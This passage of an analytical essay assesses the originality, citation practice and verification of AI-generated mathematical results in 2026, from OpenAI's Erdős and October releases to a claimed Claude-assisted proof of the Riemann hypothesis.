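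Gowers's remark suggests a rough way to grade an idea, by counting the hints a specialist would need. Hindsight makes the count too low, since a short hint can still be nearly impossible to guess. A reader's comment on vzocca quotes useful evidence from the companion paper. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had once tried to build a counterexample from number systems of bounded degree (a measure of their complexity). He also considered letting the degree grow, but thought it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The commenter says this is the approach that worked. In the patent examiner's terms, one of the world's most skilled people could have tried it but did not.

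Most mathematicians also believed the conjecture was true, so few had reason to look for a counterexample. Patent examiners treat success against such a shared belief as a sign of inventive step. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, less flatteringly credited the success to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, applied to paths that people had dismissed (quoted by Marcus in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*). His explanation is about how the model found the idea and doesn't settle how good the idea is, since a person who found the same proof through stubbornness and wide reading would still get credit for it.

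People contributed more after the model's answer than before it. ScienceAlert describes minimal human intervention beyond the initial prompt, which OpenAI published. According to the computer scientist Cal Newport, whose email Marcus quotes, professional mathematicians then picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewrote it as a standard proof.

Sawin improved the result within days by the same line of reasoning. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, which holds that a set of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. The whole-number version remains open. Solving a second problem with a technique is better evidence that the technique contains a new idea than how a companion paper describes it.

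### The August results and their missing citations

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. They came with a 249-page manuscript and proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Quartz (2026) notes that the files contained no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. The correctness of the results was therefore well supported from the start, and the difficulties arose over the questions that followed.

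OpenAI said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two cases in which specialists disputed this. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, which OpenAI presented as its own. Miller said this pointed to misconduct.

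The other case concerns groups, which are systems of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. OpenAI's model found a group that cannot be approximated this way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first. He and his colleagues then traced the key step to a combination of ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

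Neither complaint makes a theorem false, and both results pass the novelty test because no earlier document contained either one. Because of the missing citations, readers took a borrowed argument for an invented one and overestimated the answer to the fourth question. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas properly in the group theory case, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI revised its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

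Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a calmer account of a third result. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016 and left the stronger one open. The new proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with tricks that specialists in other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". If no single person knew all the tricks, the combination could not have been obvious to anyone.

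It is less clear how much searching the ten results took. Zvi's article *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American took this as the total, while Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) took it as the cost per problem. Neither figure includes problems the model failed to solve, and OpenAI did not say how many there were.

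Marcus reports in *Two critical updates re* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half of the results within a day using Fable, a model already on sale. Marcus infers that OpenAI's real advance may have been finding out which problems this kind of search could solve. That seems partly right. Alpöge knew that the ten problems were solvable, a valuable hint that OpenAI's model did not have. His success still shows that the ability was not unique to the new model.

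Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes assessing a paper as a person's contribution by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. The rule sensibly rewards choosing a problem or creating a concept. But standard tools change every few months, so a proof that received full credit in January could receive none by August unless the judge fixes the date of the tools used for comparison, as patent examiners do with prior work.

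### Ten thousand agents

In September OpenAI announced a solution to one form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The solution covers fluids pushed by a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow. The better-known question about unforced fluids remains open.

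Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, gives OpenAI's figures of about 10,000 simultaneous agents, 2.7 million messages and 88 hours. The agents worked in groups, and OpenAI added promising findings from one group to the prompts of others. OpenAI had turned to these problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. The rumour traced back to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had proved a related result about a simpler set of equations.

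Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and asked whether the model had seen them. He said he did not know. OpenAI later stated that his prompts could not have influenced the system in any way, which nobody outside the company can test. The rumour alone also suggested that problems of this kind could now be solved.

The proof also shows a limit of formal checking. Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to the proof in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different solution. A reader judging whether the idea is new would first have to find out which proof to read.

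### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer sort the claims in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The company reported full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. About 42% had complete Lean proofs, but when the article appeared on 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

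By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still counted three withdrawals in late November. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The low number of withdrawals after two months may mean that the manuscripts contain few mistakes, or that few people have read them.

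OpenAI did give a denominator this time.

| Search | Problems tried | Reported results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not published | 10 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, some of them partial | 9% |

The October share is about 6% if we count only claimed full solutions. The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the problems differ in difficulty and the DeepMind team tried only Erdős problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. To make such figures comparable, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 open problems that every system must attempt within the same budget.

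OpenAI said that most results came from one fixed procedure, each using computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It published prompts for only ten of them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as "unverified" until outsiders can use the model. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the model contributed more than OpenAI claimed.

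### A known method or a new one

The most celebrated October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region at the edge of where they could lie. The October paper excludes every zero with real part above 7/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and with this result an estimate of that number can be off by, roughly, at most 10³⁵. The full hypothesis would reduce the maximum error to about 10²⁰.

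Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. There is strong evidence that the paper is correct, since it has a Lean proof whose statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the zeta function. Opinions differ more on its originality. Leech and colleagues quote one early reader as saying "nothing much". The paper proves a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers that pass a set of divisibility tests), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem something "no one ever imagined would be proved" without also getting the full hypothesis.

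If two methods were already available and combining them proves a theorem that specialists thought out of reach, the combination was not obvious. The same is true of the painkiller and the tranquilliser, whose combined effect could not have been predicted from the known properties of each drug. The early reader may still be right that no single component is surprising.

The rest of the release is uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. The manuscripts do draw heavily on earlier work. An analysis in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* found 120 citations of the Kyoto geometer Osamu Fujino across 37 manuscripts. But long reference lists are normal in human mathematics too, and three-fifths of American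 patents are new combinations of old technologies.

The reading that these systems combine known methods at great scale is therefore well supported, but it is more useful as a description of what has been missing than as a reason to dismiss the results. Marcus cites a July lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao distinguished solving open problems from building theory. The successes so far are mostly answers to questions that someone could state in advance. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians reward solved problems only as a stand-in for new understanding, and that OpenAI collected the rewards without supplying the understanding. That criticism is too harsh on the unit-distance proof, which people understood well enough to extend within days, but it fits several of the October manuscripts. In a Financial Times report summarised by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), number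 theorist Dongryul Kim said that the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had removed technical obstacles from his own work, but he doubted that anybody understood it. His work now depends on that proof, which was still unchecked in late November.

### Proofs that nobody has read

OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, covered three main results. It released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be, and a proof about waves that also settles the Kakeya conjecture, an old problem in geometry. It withheld the third result, a 1,147-page proof that equations central to particle physics have a sound mathematical basis, while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until they release it, nobody else can start on the first question. OpenAI also said it would seek no academic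 credit for its models' discoveries, and that the expert groups would make sure the work credits earlier authors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The formal proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups from the Lean community certified it a day later. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. The groups' certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. If the certificate is sound, the October theorem about the zeta function was the strongest result for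 45 days.

Alpöge's account of who did what is unusually specific. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument relies on a calculus technique, which fails when applied to whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the proof needed. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he adds that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense.

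So a person applied a known strategy in a new setting, and the model seems to have supplied much of what made it work there. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. One can still call it new mathematics, since those structures had been available for decades and nobody had derived this theorem from them. It is harder to say how original Claude's contribution was, because the person best placed to judge it does not yet understand it.

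In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from a "pre-AI era" and that understanding the proof would take time.
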